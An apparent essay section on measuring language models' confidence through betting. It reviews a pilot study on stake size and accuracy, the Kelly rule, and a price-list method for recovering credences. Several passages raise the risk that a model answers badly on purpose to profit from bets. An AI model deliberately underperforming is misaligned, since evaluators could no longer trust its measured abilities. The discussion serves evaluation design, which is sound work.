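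Todasco (2025) let models choose how much to bet in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. Deliberate failure wasn't a problem in this pilot study because the models bet on other models' answers, which they couldn't influence. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking then predicted whether each answer would be right. In some runs they only made predictions. In others they also started with 1,000,000 invented coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction at even odds.

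The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without. The difference wasn't statistically significant with nine runs of each kind. If betting had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time (p = .089). The size of the bets was more informative.

| Stake in coins | Bets | Predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
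| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. Todasco concludes that the size of a bet shows a model's confidence in a way that a yes-or-no prediction can't. However, the models played four rounds, saw the results after each one and carried their winnings forward. Their average holdings grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million before the last round, while their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Larger bets would therefore have been right more often even if the models had staked the same amount on every prediction within a round. This could explain much of the difference in accuracy between small and large bets, but not the 98.8% accuracy of the largest bets, which is well above the average for any round.

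The largest bets may also show only that the models could distinguish the strong from the weak among the six, not easy questions from hard ones. Four of the six were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two only 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the strong four and failure for the weak two would have been correct 86% of the time, better than the models' average with or without betting.

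### Why a stake isn't a credence

Even if stakes rise with confidence, an evaluator can't convert them into credences without knowing what the bettor is trying to achieve. At even odds, someone with a credence of p who stakes s coins has an expected gain of:

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s

If p is above 0.5, every extra coin staked increases the expected gain, so a bettor who wants the highest expected winnings should stake the maximum whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. When the total stake is limited, as it was in Todasco's study, this bettor should put the maximum on the predictions most likely to be right and the minimum on nearly all the others. The stakes would then show which predictions rank highest, but not how likely they are to be right.

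Now suppose the bettor wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes them wary of losing most of it. If they stake a fraction f of their wealth on a single bet, they maximise:

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The slope is zero at the best stake, so p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. Gamblers and investors know this as the Kelly rule.

| Credence | Stake for highest expected winnings | Stake for highest expected log wealth |
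|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | the maximum | 2% of wealth |
| 0.60 | the maximum | 20% |
| 0.80 | the maximum | 60% |
| 0.99 | the maximum | 98% |

If an evaluator knew that a model followed the Kelly rule, they could calculate its credence as (1 + f)/2, where f is the fraction of its coins that it bet. Todasco thinks Qwen came closest to betting this way. But a bet of 40,000 coins out of 1,000,000 would then imply a credence of only 0.52, and bets of at least that size were right almost 99% of the time. The formula is for one bet at a time, but the models placed 150 in each round and could stake no more than they had. Bets were also limited to 100,000 coins, so in the first round a bettor following the single-bet rule would reach the maximum at a credence of just 0.55.

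### A bet that gives a number

To recover a credence, an evaluator should fix the size of the bet and vary its price. For predictions about other models' answers, the evaluator only needs to ask for a probability and compute a Brier score, and Todasco suggests such scores for future work. For a model's own answers, the evaluator can first record the answer and then offer the model a choice between two ways to win the same prize. One option wins if the answer is right, and the other wins with probability z. The evaluator offers this choice for every z from 1% to 99% and then picks one of the choices at random to count.

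If the model bets on its answer up to z = 62% and takes the stated probability from 63% upwards, its credence is between 0.62 and 0.63. As with the binarized scoring rule, risk aversion shouldn't affect the choices of a model that wants the prize. Nothing should carry over to the next question, because growing winnings would change what a choice means. This method is a price-list version of the payment that Pęski and Stewart use, so answering badly on purpose only lowers the model's chance of winning.

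The evaluator should not offer bets against the model's answer before the answer is final, since these would again let the model profit from being wrong. Repeating the choices in wording that doesn't mention betting would also help, because some weaker models require more confidence when a choice is described as a bet. If the switching point moves with the wording, or the model switches back and forth as z rises, there is no single number to report. Even if the switching point is consistent, the evaluator still has to check it against the share of answers that are right, because an invented prize may not affect the model's choices.
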